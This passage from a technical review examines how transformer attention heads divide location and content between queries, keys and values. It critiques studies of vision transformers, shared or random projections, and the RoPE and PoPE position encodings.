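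RoPE restricts M further. It inserts a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the tokens, between the two projections, so the score becomes x_i W_Q R W_K^T x_j^T. Applying M then preserves the scores at every distance only if MRM^−1 = R for every R. If each pair of entries turns at its own speed, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head of 128 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128. The restriction doesn't apply to the values, since RoPE normally leaves them unrotated.

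The reparametrisation argument therefore shows that the results from the value graph depend on a reasonable assumption about training that Zhang and colleagues did not check, but it does not refute those results.

### Matched pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) offers a way to study the product directly. It writes the query-key circuit as a sum of simple parts:

W_Q W_K^T = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

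The u's are directions of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. Each σ is a positive number that gives the strength of its part. The score between two tokens then becomes

x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T = Σ_n (x_i u_n) σ_n (x_j v_n)

Each term in this sum is a mode. It makes a token whose running vector points along u_n attend more to tokens whose vectors point along v_n, and it depends only on the vectors' components in those two directions. A head of ViT-Base has at most 64 modes. Because the modes come from the product, the choice of M does not affect them.

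The three patches in the earlier example have numbers for cat, car and horizontal place: A = (1, 0, −1), B = (0, 1, −1) and C = (1, 0, 1). If a head has one mode of strength 3 that matches cats with cats and another of strength 1 that matches place with place, patch A scores 3 + 1 = 4 with itself, 0 + 1 = 1 with B, the car on the same side, and 3 − 1 = 2 with C, the cat on the other side. A's query and key each contain both identity and location, so neither label fits the whole vector, although each mode can be described clearly.

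The two directions of a mode can also represent different kinds of information. In the head where a cat patch attends to the right side of the image, u represents cats and v represents location. The queries and keys of such a head therefore can't be described as carrying a single kind of information.

The decomposition forces the directions to be at right angles, but the features a network uses need not be, so one mode may blend several features. σ also depends only on the weights, so a mode with a large σ has little effect if few tokens in real images point along its directions.

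### Whether patches look for patches like themselves

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) used modes to examine the common belief that patches in image models attend mainly to similar patches and so group the parts of an object together. Their paper, *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, covers 16 vision transformers from six families, including the original ViT, CLIP and DINO.

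They first examined the attention weights on 2,001 pictures, each showing a group of similar objects and one odd object. In each picture they chose one patch on the odd object and one on the group, and measured how much attention each patch gave to its own kind, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, patches in early layers gave most attention to their own kind of object. In deeper layers, they gave increasing amounts to the background or to the other kind.

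This trend could also arise because attention spreads over greater distances in deeper layers, and wider attention is likely to take in more background, whatever features the queries match. Pan and colleagues' second measurement avoids this problem because it uses only the weights. For each mode, they computed the cosine between u and v. A cosine of 1 means that tokens with a feature attend to other tokens with the same feature. A cosine of 0 means that they attend to tokens with an unrelated feature, and a negative cosine means that they attend to tokens with the opposite feature. The average, weighted by σ, was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models.

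The cosine rose again in the last few layers of some models: DINO, DeiT-style models trained with a teacher network, the largest ViTs, and SimMIM, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. In SimMIM, the rise disappeared after further training to classify images. Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction needs consistency between patches, whereas classification gathers information from different parts of a scene. If they are right, the same architecture can learn to match similar patches or dissimilar ones, depending on the task.

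This may explain the low score for category that Zhang and colleagues got from their query-key graph. In the later layers of many vision transformers, Pan and colleagues found something similar to the hypothetical head in which cats attend to cars, and whose graph would not group the cats together. Pan and colleagues did not study Stable Diffusion, so their finding explains its low score only if its layers behave in the same way.

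Many of the modes were also interpretable. Some linked parts of one object, and others linked related objects or the foreground with the background. Pan and colleagues add that people who segment images with vision transformers have got their best results using keys as features, which would be surprising if keys mainly encoded location. But the cosine between u and v doesn't indicate whether two patches match because of their content or their location.

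### Separating position from content

A team at Harvard addressed that ambiguity in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026). Before looking at the modes, they split each token's running vector at each layer into three parts:

x = μ + p + c

The mean μ is the average over all images and positions. The position part p is the average over all images at that token's position, minus μ. The content part c is whatever remains. Suppose one entry of the vector averages 2 overall and 5 at the top left patch, and equals 4 at that patch in a particular photograph. The mean is 2, the position part is 3 and the content part is −1.

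The team applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two models of similar design, a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images and a DINOv2-B/14 trained without labels. Each model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 modes per head, or 9,216 modes in total. Models of this type normally add position vectors.

A linear probe that predicted a patch's exact position from the running vectors was almost always right in the early layers. Its accuracy fell with depth, more slowly in DINOv2 than in the ViT, and ended at about 20% in both. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

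To find out what the heads do with this information, the team measured the energy of each combination of parts in each mode. If f is the part of the vector on the query side and g the part on the key side, the energy of mode n is

‖(f u_n) σ_n (g v_n)‖^2

A combination's energy in a mode is the squared size of its contribution to the scores through that mode. Energy depends on both the weights and the images, so a strong mode that few tokens activate has little energy. Three parts on each side give nine combinations. Merging those that differ only in order, such as content with position and position with content, leaves six.

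In both models, matches of content with content and of content with position together accounted for most of the energy, particularly in deeper layers. The team shows this in charts, without percentages. DINOv2 had more energy in matches between content and position than the ViT did in every layer, and its energy was spread over many modes, while the ViT's was concentrated in a few.

The team also displayed individual modes from DINOv2. Modes that match content with content connected an eye with the head or an ear with the snout. Modes that match position with position ran from left to right or top to bottom, or formed waves across the image, regardless of what it showed. Mixed modes responded to parts of objects differently depending on where those parts were.

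The two models also represent the grid of patches differently. When the team plotted the position parts in three dimensions, those of DINOv2 kept the shape of a flat sheet through all 12 layers, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the ViT, the sheet had shrunk almost to a line by the fifth layer. The team believes that keeping the grid intact while the content changes helps DINOv2 to recognise whole shapes, but this is a hypothesis based on two models that also differ in patch size and in DINOv2's extra register tokens. The plots do show that later layers of the ViT have a poorer map of the image available when they compute their queries and keys.

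### What counts as content

The finding that content dominates depends on how the method separates content from position. If the sky is usually at the top, the average vector there contains some typical sky, which the method counts as position. The method can also count an effect of position as content. Suppose that one entry of the vector is 1 for cats on the left and cars on the right, and −1 for cars on the left and cats on the right. If cats and cars are equally common on both sides, the entry averages 0 at every position, so the method assigns all of it to content, even though it depends as much on location as on category.

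The Harvard team tested the split by training a probe to find position in the content part, and the probe did no better than chance. This check is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the average at each position gives the content part the same average everywhere, which removes the kind of difference that this type of linear probe relies on. The probe would miss information of the cat-and-car kind.

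The split also counts as content some energy that has no effect on the attention weights. If a photograph is dark, all its patches may share a component that reflects darkness, which the split assigns to content because it varies between photographs. But a component shared by all the keys in an image adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so the softmax cancels it. The position parts contain no such component because they average to zero across the image by construction. The team mentions averages for individual images as a possible extension, and subtracting them would show how much this matters.

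Content is also broader than object identity, since it includes colour, texture, brightness and anything else that differs from one photograph to another. The energy results are good evidence that these vision transformers don't match patches mainly by fixed position, but they don't show how much of the matching depends on the kind of object a patch belongs to.

### Heads with different jobs

The Harvard team then asked whether each mode handles one kind of information or a mixture. They plotted every mode in a triangle whose corners stand for the mean, position and content. Most modes lay near a corner, even more so in DINOv2 than in the ViT. Whole heads also separated into those that match by content, by position or by both.

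The plot can make modes look purer than they are, because the team divided each mode's energy by the head's total for that type of match. Suppose a head has two modes with content energies of 90 and 10, and each has a position energy of 1. The weaker mode has 10% of the head's content energy and 50% of its position energy. If we ignore other types of match, the plot puts this mode near the position corner, although it has ten times as much content energy as position energy. The division also makes the shares for each type of match add up to one in every head, so the team must have used a different calculation to compare content and position across layers, which the paper doesn't explain.

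It is also not quite clear whether specialisation belongs to heads or to modes. The main text describes heads as specialised units, but an appendix places the fine-grained specialisation in modes, because different modes within one head can serve different kinds of matching. Both can be true if most heads have one main kind of matching and a few modes that differ. A label such as "positional" would then describe most of what a head does.

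The paper doesn't establish whether the ViT's modes match like with like, because its main text and a chart caption contradict each other. The main text describes the paired directions as highly aligned and nearly symmetric, which would mean that patches attend to patches like themselves. The caption gives the ViT negative cosines, which would mean that patches attend to their opposites. The caption also describes both models as moving from high alignment in early layers to nearly perpendicular directions in deep ones, a trend that agrees with Pan and colleagues.

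Evidence for specialised heads predates this method. In 2023, Yeh and colleagues plotted the queries and keys from all 144 heads of a ViT with 32-by-32-pixel patches. In these scatterplots, a query and a key that match well usually lie close together. When they gave the model artificial images with gradual changes of colour or brightness, patches clustered by hue in one head and by brightness in another, regardless of their position in the image. Another head arranged striped patterns by stripe width and angle.

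The same model had heads that matched patches by location. In the first two layers, Yeh and colleagues found four heads that linked patches with their nearest neighbours to the left, to the right, above or below. Similar heads in the third and fourth layers linked whole rows or columns. The researchers found these heads by browsing plots that showed only ten images per head for this model, so they cannot say how common each type is. The examples still show that no single description covers what all of this model's queries and keys encode.

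Similarly, in the one-layer language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a few heads strongly preferred certain relative positions, such as the current or previous word. Most of the others used much of their capacity to copy earlier words that could plausibly come next. Unusually, these models added position codes immediately before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K, so the codes reached the queries and keys but not the values. Even so, most heads matched largely by content.

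Two-layer transformers can develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. To do this, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, so the key at that position has to contain the identity of the preceding token, rather than of the token at that position. A head in the first layer copies that identity there.

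### Object and background heads in multimodal models

The most recent work on specialised heads concerns multimodal models, which combine a vision transformer with a language model. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-layer vision transformers from scratch under the same conditions. In one, every patch could attend to every other patch in all layers. In the other, 28 layers restricted attention to separate windows, which saves computation.

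The researchers added up the attention that each patch received in each head. With unrestricted attention, some heads attended more to objects and others more to the background, and this was consistent for a given head across images. When attention was restricted to windows, the heads looked much more alike, and their maps showed the edges of the windows as a grid.

To measure the difference, He and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen object patch received more attention than a randomly chosen background patch. A head scores 0.7 if it favours either objects or background 70% of the time, and 0.5 if it has no preference. The average over all heads, layers and images was 0.606 with unrestricted attention and 0.577 with windowed attention. Among 16 publicly available image encoders and multimodal models, the 11 with unrestricted attention averaged about 0.631 and the five with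 windowed attention averaged 0.585, with no overlap between the two groups' scores.

These averages are close to 0.5, so the typical head has only a mild preference, even though the selected heatmaps are striking. The index also takes the stronger direction separately for each image, so a head that favoured objects in one photograph and the background in the next would count as specialised. The evidence for stable roles therefore comes from the heatmaps, not the index. Because photographers tend to put objects near the centre, a head that favoured central patches could be mistaken for an object head, and the index does not distinguish selection by content from selection by location.

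Unlike researchers who studied finished models, He and colleagues varied the attention pattern and kept the rest of the training fixed, so they could observe what makes heads specialise. Letting the windows overlap raised the score from 0.577 to 0.588. Reordering the patches, so that neighbours in the sequence were more often neighbours in the image, raised it to 0.600. So specialisation depends partly on which patches a head can compare. Designs with higher scores also did better on a set of 22 benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.86, but the researchers don't claim that specialisation caused the improvement.

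*Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) adds that in several multimodal models, only a small subset of heads consistently attends to the image regions relevant to a question. The paper supports this with example attention maps, which are stronger evidence that such heads exist than that they are rare.

All these studies classify heads by where their attention goes. A chapter of *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) instead examines what a head adds to the running vector. Its method, Head Pursuit, expresses that contribution as a combination of a few directions, each tied to a word in the model's vocabulary. The method identifies heads that specialise in colours, numbers or sentiment, and changing those heads can steer what the model writes. So heads also differ in the information that passes through their value-output circuits, and a general label such as "identity" for all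 values would miss this.

### What remains of the claim about location

It is more defensible to say that some heads and some modes match by location, and that their number varies with the model and the depth of the layer, than to say that queries and keys carry location. The the latter claim is wrong as a general rule about transformers. The ViT and DINOv2 had precise location available in their early layers, but their heads still matched patches mostly by content. The ViT that Yeh and colleagues examined had both heads for colour and heads for rows.

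Zhang and colleagues may still be right about Stable Diffusion, since it is a different kind of network with a different task and none of these studies examined its modes. But their clustering method may have favoured location, because it looked for a few features that fit a whole batch of 160 photographs. Every photograph has a left side, while a mode that connects ears with snouts is active only where there are animals, so a weak signal for position could outweigh stronger ones that vary between photographs. The Harvard team's split needs only averages over images, so researchers could apply it to Stable Diffusion to test whether position accounts for most of the energy there.

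Most of this evidence does not test the claim that values carry identity. Pan and colleagues and the Harvard team analysed only the query-key circuit, and a head that matches patches by content can still pass on either content or location. But content in the queries and keys does weaken the idea of a division of labour, because finding identity in the values would no longer set them apart from the queries and keys.

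## The view that three separate projections are largely redundant

Many transformers trained without three separately learned projections perform nearly as well as standard ones, which suggests that a transformer doesn't need to put different information into queries, keys and values. Some researchers have used one matrix for two of the vectors, or for all three. Others have removed the query projection, or left the query and key projections at their random starting values. These models lose more performance on text than on image classification.

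Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, compared the standard design with three restricted ones on images, text and lists of digits. The first uses one matrix to produce both the key and the value (K = V), the second uses one for the query and the key (Q = K), and the third uses one for all three vectors (Q = K = V). The researchers left out Q = V, which they considered the least natural combination. They trained the models from scratch with each restriction in place and kept the other settings the same.

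### Language models with two projections or one

The language models had about 300 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Kayyam and colleagues compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among five equally likely tokens.

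The standard model reached a perplexity of 5.11 on validation text. Perplexity was 3.1% higher in the K = V model (5.27), 4.9% higher in the Q = K model (5.36), and 25.4% higher in the model with a single projection for all three vectors (6.41). In models with 1.2 billion parameters, K = V raised perplexity by 2.5%, from 5.004 to 5.128. The researchers reported no results for the other two designs at that size.

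Sharing a projection through K = V also makes the 300-million-parameter model 7% smaller, and Kayyam and colleagues did not train a standard model of that size. Part of the 3.1% may therefore come from the smaller size rather than the sharing.

They also tested the 1.2-billion-parameter models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The K = V model scored 36.0% and the standard model 36.4%, which they take as a sign that K = V reduces performance little in practice. But random guessing would score about 35%, since three of the benchmarks offer four answers and two offer two. Both models were barely above chance, so a difference between them could hardly have shown up in these scores.

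### How one vector can serve as key and value

A head with K = V can still match patches by location and pass on their identity. The three patches in the earlier example were A = (1, 0, −1), B = (0, 1, −1) and C = (1, 0, 1), whose numbers stand for cat, car and place. If each patch's whole vector is both its key and its value, and W_Q selects only the place and scales it so that A's weights are again 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, the weighted sum of the values is (0.53, 0.47, −0.87). If W_O then discards the third number, the head adds (0.53, 0.47) to patch A, exactly as the head with separate keys for place and values for identity did.

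In this head, W_Q and W_O separate location from identity, as W_K and W_V did before. Both now have to fit into the same 64 numbers, whereas separate projections could give 64 to each.

Q = K = V is more restrictive. To pass on identity, the head must include it in the shared vector, so identity also affects the matching. The head can reduce this effect by storing identity at a small scale and magnifying it with W_O, but can't eliminate it. This plausibly explains why the third design did so much worse on text than the other two.

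### Image models with a single projection

In image classification, transformers with a single projection were about as accurate as those with three. Kayyam and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to classify four sets of images, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs in 100 categories, and to pick the odd one out of ten images. Average accuracy was 0.758 for the standard design with three separate projections, 0.759 for K = V, 0.766 for Q = K and 0.763 for Q = K = V.

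The researchers also trained models with the dimensions of ViT-Base on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 categories. The single-projection model had the highest accuracy, 0.381, and the standard design had the lowest, 0.331. But they trained each model only once, for 20 passes through the data, and all the accuracies are low. A more restricted model may learn faster in a short run, so these results aren't good evidence that one projection is better.

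The results do show that a small image classifier doesn't need to divide location and identity between its queries, keys and values, because these can't carry different information when they are the same vector. However, the classifier outputs only one label per image, so it may need little information about location.

Segmentation demands more because the model has to label every pixel. Hwa, Holmes and Drechsler tried Q = K on abdominal scans, and Kayyam and colleagues reprint their results. The overlap between predicted and actual organs was 0.873 with Q = K and 0.872 with three projections. But the Q = K model kept a separate value projection, so it could still have put location in the shared query-key projection and identity in the value.

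### Symmetric scores and the pull towards oneself

If Q = K, the score from token i to token j, k_i k_j^T, equals the score from j to i. Kayyam and colleagues blame this symmetry for poor results on two tasks, reversing a list of digits and swapping its two halves. They argue that these tasks require directional matching, which symmetric scores can't express.

Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the matching these tasks require is symmetric. Reversing a list of five digits requires positions 1 and 5 to draw on each other, and swapping the halves of a list of six requires the same of positions 1 and 4.

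A likelier obstacle is that each token matches itself too well. Suppose that tokens i and j both gave each other a higher score than they gave themselves. Then k_i k_j^T would be larger than both k_i k_i^T and k_j k_j^T, and

‖k_i − k_j‖^2 = k_i k_i^T + k_j k_j^T − 2k_i k_j^T

would be negative, which is impossible for a squared length. In every pair, at least one token must therefore give itself as much weight as it gives its partner, or more. Kayyam and colleagues noticed these large self-scores too. Their sample attention maps for the two tasks have the shape of an X, with one stroke for each token's partner and the other for the token itself.

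The accuracies also suggest that symmetry is only part of the problem. On the reversal task, accuracy was 0.529 for the standard design, 0.510 for K = V, 0.475 for Q = K and 0.295 for Q = K = V. The last two designs both have symmetric attention scores, but accuracy was much lower only for Q = K = V, which also lacks a separate value projection. These figures are averages over many settings, with only two passes through the training data, so they partly measure how fast each design learns.

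The researchers then added a learned term to each score that depends only on the two positions. This term allows i's score for j to differ from j's score for i, and it can lower each token's score for itself. Average accuracy over five list tasks rose from 0.724 to 0.761 for Q = K, slightly above the 0.758 for standard attention, and from 0.651 to 0.700 for Q = K = V.

Image classification rarely requires a patch to copy information from one particular other patch while giving no weight to itself. The model can combine evidence from similar patches, and symmetric attention scores work well for that.

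### Whether Q = K "fails" in language models

Kayyam and colleagues conclude that K = V "works" and Q = K "fails", but the perplexities differ by only 1.7% (5.27 for K = V and 5.36 for Q = K), and each is a single figure reported at one model size. They also recommend, for phones and other small devices, a version of K = V in which all heads share one set of keys. Its perplexity is 5.36, the same as that of Q = K, yet they rate its quality as good and that of Q = K as moderate.

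The conclusion makes more sense as a claim about memory. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Setting K = V halves this cache because one vector serves as both key and value. Setting Q = K doesn't shrink the cache, because the model doesn't store queries and still needs both keys and values.

The paper's explanation of the 4.9% is also inconsistent. In a language model of this kind, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model uses only one of the two equal scores for each pair of tokens. Kayyam and colleagues make this point to explain why they didn't add the position term to their language models. Yet they later attribute the loss to symmetric attention, which they say breaks the direction that language requires.

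Setting Q = K can still harm such a model. In an induction head, for example, queries and keys hold the identities of different tokens, so a matrix that produces both must put both identities into each vector. The score then also includes unwanted matches, such as current token with current token.

### Sharing keys and values across heads

Engineers more often save memory by sharing keys and values between heads. In multi-query attention, each head computes its own queries, but all heads use one set of keys and one set of values. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one set of each. Kayyam and colleagues trained both kinds of model with separate keys and values and with K = V, which gives six comparisons.

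| Model | Perplexity, separate K and V | Perplexity, K = V | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, one set per head | 5.11 | 5.27 | 3.1% |
| 300M, four sets | 5.15 | 5.32 | 3.3% |
| 300M, one set | 5.19 | 5.36 | 3.3% |
| 1.2B, one set per head | 5.004 | 5.128 | 2.5% |
| 1.2B, eight sets | 5.030 | 5.158 | 2.5% |
| 1.2B, one set | 5.057 | 5.212 | 3.1% |

The increase is between 2.5% and 3.3% every time. An increase this consistent is unlikely to be noise, even without repeated runs, so separate values do seem to help a language model.

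Sharing keys and values across heads raises perplexity less than using the same projection for both. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, multi-query attention removes 179 million parameters and raises perplexity by 1.1%, while K = V removes 92 million and raises it by 2.5%. By this measure, having different keys and values in each head matters less than having values that differ from keys, which counts against the idea that keys and values are interchangeable. The multi-query result also means that 32 heads can attend to different tokens when only their queries differ, so one set of keys must contain whatever all the heads match on.

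Developers of large models have adopted both kinds of sharing. Gemma 4, a family of language models from Google, has local layers, in which tokens attend only to nearby tokens, and global layers, which cover the whole text. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the 31-billion-parameter version has 50 local and 10 global layers, and keys and values are the same in the global ones. Facebook Research says these layers reuse the output of the key projection as the value, after normalising the two separately. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) adds that keys and values in the global layers have 512 numbers instead of 256, which makes up for some of the lost capacity.

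In *kv sharing*, Raschka describes a further step in Gemma 4, in which some layers reuse the keys and values of earlier layers but compute their own queries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model that compresses the stored vectors of several tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) reports that another way of shrinking the cache gave competitive losses in models of up to 6.3 billion parameters with about half the usual cache.

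These designs show that sharing is practical in large models. They are weaker evidence about what separate values would add, because the developers chose them to save memory. In Gemma 4, only the global layers use shared keys and values, and most layers are local.

### Absorbing the query projection into other weights

In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) argue for a different kind of redundancy. They keep three distinct vectors but remove the matrix W_Q by rewriting the rest of the network.

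Their proof starts from the fact that an attention layer reads the running vectors, stacked as the rows of X, only through the products XW_Q, XW_K and XW_V. Suppose that W_Q, taken across all heads, is a square matrix with an inverse. Let the network store X' = XW_Q instead of X. The queries are then X' itself, and new key and value matrices recover the old keys and values:

X'(W_Q^−1 W_K) = XW_K

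X'(W_Q^−1 W_V) = XW_V

The layer no longer needs W_Q, and each head takes its own slice of the running vector as its query. This requires every matrix that writes to the running vector to absorb W_Q, and every matrix that reads from it to absorb the inverse.

The rewriting can remove W_Q from only one layer. Each layer has its own W_Q, but skip connections carry the same running vector past each attention layer and each feed-forward network, so the vector stays in one set of coordinates throughout. To remove W_Q from every layer, Karbevski and Mijoski must also assume either that the network has skip connections only around attention, so that each feed-forward network can change the coordinates for the next layer, or that all layers have identical weights.

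The proof also assumes that the network has no normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector before attention and before the feed-forward network. Its result depends on the coordinates, and the researchers show that a standard feed-forward network can't exactly undo the effect. The proof therefore doesn't cover typical transformers, which have normalisation and both kinds of skip connection.

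Even where it applies, the proof has no bearing on whether queries, keys and values specialise. The rewritten network has a different running vector but computes exactly the same queries, keys and values, so any division of information between them remains. The earlier argument with the matrix M instead changes the queries and keys and keeps the running vector the same. The proof also works equally well for removing W_K or W_V, so it doesn't show that queries are less important.

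Karbevski and Mijoski tested whether ordinary transformers can do without W_Q by training small language models with normalisation and all the usual skip connections. A standard model with 124 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.944, and a model without W_Q reached the same loss with 117 million. Two standard models shrunk to about that size in other ways did slightly worse, at 2.955 and 2.956. When they removed W_Q and used the saved parameters to enlarge the feed-forward networks, the loss fell to 2.929.

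The models without W_Q also used peak learning rates about three to four times higher than the standard ones. Karbevski and Mijoski chose these rates by experiment but report no similar search for the standard models, and they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Better tuning could explain differences this small. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a small language model can work without a query matrix, since earlier layers can learn to write suitable queries directly into the running vector.

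### Freezing queries and keys at random

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, kept all three projections but left W_Q and W_K at their random starting values while training the rest of the network as usual. The attention weights still depended on the input, because the random matrices acted on running vectors that training had shaped. For comparison, the researchers built a second model whose attention weights were random and the same for every input.

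| Task | Standard | Random W_Q and W_K | Fixed random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an item's partner from a list of pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeatedly finding what followed a token's last occurrence | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

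The first two tasks require a model to find a particular token, and the network with random projections could still do them. It formed an induction head, although its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists grew longer. The last three tasks didn't require input-dependent attention.

Dong and colleagues also prove that one attention layer with random queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function whose outputs depend only on earlier inputs, provided the inputs are bounded. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the layer will be a practical size.

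On language, the researchers call the random projections competitive and "surprisingly close" to the standard model. They report log perplexities of 3.07 against the standard model's 2.78 on Wikipedia articles, and 3.16 against 3.05 on educational web pages. The logarithm makes the gaps look small, but in ordinary perplexity they are increases of about 34% and 12%. Kayyam and colleagues call an increase of 25.4% catastrophic. The models and texts differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to rely on the measured increases rather than the researchers' descriptions of them.

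A random matrix mixes all the features of the running vector, roughly in proportion to their strength, so it can't isolate location and discard identity. The success on retrieval therefore shows that heads can specialize without trained query and key projections, because the rest of the network can adapt the running vectors to the random projections. The losses on language suggest that trained projections still help when a model has to handle many kinds of matching at once.

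### What restricted models can show about standard ones

A network that can manage with shared projections may still specialise when it has separate ones, as some image models do. Setting Q = K turns the query-key circuit into W_K W_K^T, whose modes each pair a direction with itself. The cosine between the two directions of a mode would then be 1 in every head. Pan and colleagues measured this cosine in standard vision transformers and found that its average fell to 0 in some layers. Those models had learned kinds of matching that Q = K rules out, although Kayyam and colleagues' small classifiers did just as well without them.

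The same could be true of values. A K = V model learns from the start to fit everything into one vector, so its success doesn't show whether the keys and values of a standard model contain the same things. Kayyam and colleagues suggest that values may matter less than people assume, or that keys may have enough room to serve as values too. The second explanation could hold even if standard models separate location and identity completely. Kayyam and colleagues also didn't train any image generators, so their results don't directly test Zhang and colleagues' finding about Stable Diffusion.

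Kayyam and colleagues report that, in trained models with three separate projections, the key and value matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys and 0.31 for queries and values. They take this as evidence that keys and values are redundant.

The paper doesn't explain how these figures were computed, and their interpretation depends on the method. If the matrices were compared entry by entry, unrelated matrices of this size would score almost exactly 0, so 0.73 would be remarkably high. But that cosine changes when a head's coordinates are rotated, and even weight decay doesn't fix their rotation. Comparing W_K W_K^T with W_V W_V^T would avoid this problem, but two unrelated random square matrices score about 0.5 on that measure, so 0.73 would be much less impressive.

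The researchers add that the key and value matrices have similar effective ranks, 687 and 702 out of 1,024. Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses. The similarity is weak evidence of redundancy, because a matrix that extracts location and one that extracts identity can use the same number of directions.

A more direct test would be to train a linear model to predict each token's value from its key in a standard transformer. The result wouldn't depend on the coordinate system used for either vector. Accurate predictions would mean that the value adds little information to the key. If keys carried only location, they would predict identity no better than location does.

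## Whether the location and identity split holds in other models

Zhang and colleagues found that matches between queries and keys in Stable Diffusion mostly follow location, while similarity between values mostly follows category. If training generally produces this split, it should also appear in language models and image classifiers, however they encode position. The split could instead come from the position code, in which case it should appear mainly in models that insert position into queries and keys. Or it could be specific to Stable Diffusion, which removes noise and has no position code in its attention layers.

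The evidence from other models comes from researchers with other aims. Some wanted to improve RoPE or explain unusually large numbers in queries and keys. Others wanted to know which vectors are best for matching parts of objects, or how attention heads in language models behave on average.

### How RoPE mixes content with distance

RoPE rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys, which puts position into both. Both also carry content, which W_Q and W_K take from the running vector. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues showed in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (2025) how position and content interfere with each other.

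They described each pair of entries by its length μ and its angle φ instead of by two coordinates. For a query at position t and a key at position s, a pair that turns by θ per token adds this amount to the score:

μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

The lengths determine how strongly the pair affects the score, and the angles determine the distance at which it matches best. Both depend on what the tokens are, so changing the content can change that distance.

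Suppose a pair turns by 30 degrees per token and the query is (1, 0) before rotation. The key of the word "cat" is (1, 0), and the key of "car" is (0, 1), which has the same length but points 90 degrees further round. At the query's own position, "cat" scores 1 and "car" scores 0. Three tokens earlier, the scores are reversed. This pair therefore can't give higher scores to "cat" regardless of distance, or to nearby tokens regardless of what they are.

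Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' alternative, polar coordinate position embedding (PoPE), lets content affect only the lengths. It passes each entry of a query or key through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), which turns any number into a positive one, and uses the result as a length. The angle depends only on the token's position. Each entry then adds

μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + δ)

to the score, where δ is a learned constant that is the same for all tokens. Different entries can still prefer different distances, but an entry no longer prefers one distance for cats and another for cars.

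The researchers trained pairs of transformers that differed only in their position code. In one task, each model received a string of letters, one letter from that string and an offset. Given "z" and −3, for instance, it had to find the z and name the letter three places to its left. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 11% with RoPE and 95% with PoPE.

This shows that training had difficulty separating content from distance with RoPE, but not that RoPE makes it impossible. A head with RoPE could keep its pairs at fixed angles and let content change only their lengths, which would give it a score much like PoPE's. The RoPE models didn't learn that solution or any other that worked.

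PoPE's gains on real data were much smaller, although it did better in every comparison:

| Data | RoPE | PoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (loss) | 0.508 | 0.489 |
| Piano music (loss) | 1.501 | 1.486 |
| Human genome (loss) | 4.217 | 4.152 |
| Web text, 124M parameters (perplexity) | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| Web text, 253M parameters (perplexity) | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| Web text, 774M parameters (perplexity) | 15.85 | 15.45 |

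On web text, the improvement grows from 1.0% in the smallest model to 2.5% in the largest. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the RoPE models got much worse on sequences up to ten times as long, while the PoPE models remained largely stable. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the RoPE models' decline to the angles φ, which can shift the preferred distance of the slowest pairs in ways that affect only texts longer than those used in training.

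It is less certain that the gains on language come from separating content and position. Without softplus, entries can be negative, and a negative entry turns its arrow by 180 degrees, so content can again change the preferred distance. Removing softplus raised the smallest model's perplexity to 21.57, about the same as with RoPE, which fits the explanation. But replacing softplus with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, keeps content out of the angles just as well, and perplexity was still 21.55, exactly the RoPE figure. Separation was therefore not enough by itself, though ReLU may have cancelled the benefit in some other way, for instance by setting many entries to zero.

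Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use "what" and "where" differently from Zhang and colleagues. For Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, both terms describe the match between queries and keys, and neither refers to the values. The letter task shows why a head might need both, since it requires finding one token by its identity and then another by its distance from the first. Engineers build position into the queries and keys of language models with RoPE or PoPE, while content is there because the tasks require it.

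The experiments also provide rare causal evidence that the position code affects what training puts into queries and keys. Two 124-million-parameter models, one with RoPE and one with PoPE, had the same data and training settings. The RoPE model had large entries at only a few rotation speeds, while the PoPE model had them across the whole range, including the fast speeds in every layer but the first.

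### Extreme entries in queries and keys

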